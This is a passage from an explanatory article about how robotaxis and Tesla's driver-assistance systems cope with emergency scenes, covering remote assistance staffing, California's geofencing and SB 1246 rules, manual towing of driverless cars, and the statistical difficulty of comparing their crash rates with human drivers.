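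### Remote help and closed areas

Companies can reduce the harm without improving the cameras. Remote assistance staff look at a car's surroundings through its sensors and suggest or approve a way forward, but they generally don't steer it. Waymo has about 70 of them on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43.

That can be enough on an ordinary day. Suppose each car needs two minutes of help every four hours, so that on average 25 agents are busy and 45 are free. If a large emergency then stops 100 cars at once, 55 have to wait while officers try to clear the road. The real workload is unknown because the seven companies Senator Markey questioned in early 2026 refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to a separate letter from his office (2026).

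Remote help also usually depends on the car requesting it. A robotaxi that recognises a confusing closure can stop and request help, but if it mistakes the closed lane for an empty one, nothing triggers a request. At 30 m/s it could pass the 180 m taper from the earlier example in 6 s, so staff who happened to be watching would barely have time to react.

Emergency geofencing avoids this weakness because it doesn't rely on the car detecting the scene. Officials send the company the boundaries of an area, and the company instructs its cars to stay out. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to direct their driverless vehicles to leave or avoid such an area within two minutes of the message, according to Legal 500. Companies must also answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and fit each car with a two-way voice link, so that an officer beside it can speak to a person.

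Two minutes is still a long time for a car that is already close, because at 13 m/s (about 30 mph) it travels 1.6 km in that time. Someone also has to send the message, and the first officers at a crash have more urgent things to do. Geofencing is therefore most useful at longer closures. The Fairfield closure followed a crash about an hour earlier, which would have left time for a message, but the California rule covers driverless vehicles and not a Level 2 car with a driver.

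From July 2028, a new California law, SB 1246, will require companies to send local technicians to move stuck cars and to have enough capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once. Cities will be able to seek up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The Austin and Dallas delays reportedly lasted minutes, well short of that limit. The law's reporting rules may be more useful, because the state will have to publish quarterly statistics for each company.

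If nothing else works, someone has to move the car manually. Waymo says it has trained nearly 300 responders in San Diego, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). Tesla's Cybercab is harder to move because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* reports that responders have to use its touchscreen, which an Austin fire captain fears could fail if they have gloves or dirty hands, or if the screen is cracked or has no power. Jalopnik knew of no case so far of a Cybercab obstructing an emergency.

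### Whether people do better

Human drivers hit parked emergency vehicles too, which is why every US state has a law requiring drivers to slow down or move over for them. Determining whether automated vehicles hit them more often requires knowing how many emergency scenes each group passes, and that number is missing for Autopilot.

The crash rate per emergency scene is uncertain by much more than the usual statistical error. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, a count of 16 is consistent with a long-run average of roughly 9 to 26, a range that spans less than a factor of three. But if Teslas on Autopilot passed 100,000 emergency scenes in those years, they crashed at one in 6,250, and if they passed a million, they crashed at one in 62,500. The public documents are consistent with either figure.

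The way cases are selected also makes these records harder to interpret. NHTSA began with crashes into emergency vehicles because they had attracted its attention, so their number can't be used to estimate what share of Autopilot crashes they make up. Cities' records depend on who complains. Austin has logged complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos since July 2024, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026), but a rising total could reflect more cars or more willingness to report incidents. A University of California, Berkeley, researcher is now surveying responders nationwide and has invited those who have never encountered a driverless car on a call, according to Police1's *Survey asks police, fire and EMS*. This should make the sample less selective, although responders who have had a bad experience may still be more likely to reply.

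Overall safety comparisons don't show how robotaxis perform at emergency scenes. Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in an IIHS study cited in Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026). The study comes from outside the company and is good evidence about ordinary driving, but it leaves out cases where robotaxis block emergency responders, and its overall figure can hide a weakness at rare scenes. If human drivers had 1,000 crashes over some distance, five of them at emergency scenes, robotaxis could have 320 over the same distance, 50 of them at emergency scenes. They would then have 68% fewer crashes overall but ten times as many at emergency scenes.

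Tesla's claims are weaker still. Its executives have called FSD up to ten times safer than a human driver. In their letter, the senators object that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with a broader federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, and counted a crash as FSD's only if the system was active within 5 s of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 s. At an emergency scene, a driver might take control 6 s before impact and still hit the patrol car, and Tesla would not count the crash as FSD's. None of the figures in the letter is specific to emergency scenes.

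There seems to be no published crash rate for human drivers at emergency scenes either, but a state could estimate one from police records of where and how long lanes were closed, counts of passing cars, and crash reports. For example, if a state had 1,000 one-hour closures a year, 2,000 cars passed each one, and drivers hit 20 parked emergency vehicles in total, the rate would be one emergency vehicle hit per 100,000 passing cars.

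Even with that figure, judging robotaxis by their crashes would take a long time. By the earlier rule (3 divided by the rate), a fleet would need to pass 300,000 scenes without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. The fleet of 3,000 cars above, which as a whole passes one flare line every 40 hours, would need nearly 1,400 years to do that.

Wrong turns into closed lanes are much more common, as Waymo's 13 cases in two months of 2026 suggest. A regulator could get a usable failure rate far sooner by asking for every such entry and the number of closures the fleet passed correctly. It would need the same count for human drivers, who also sometimes drive on the wrong side of a row of cones and usually back out before anyone records it.
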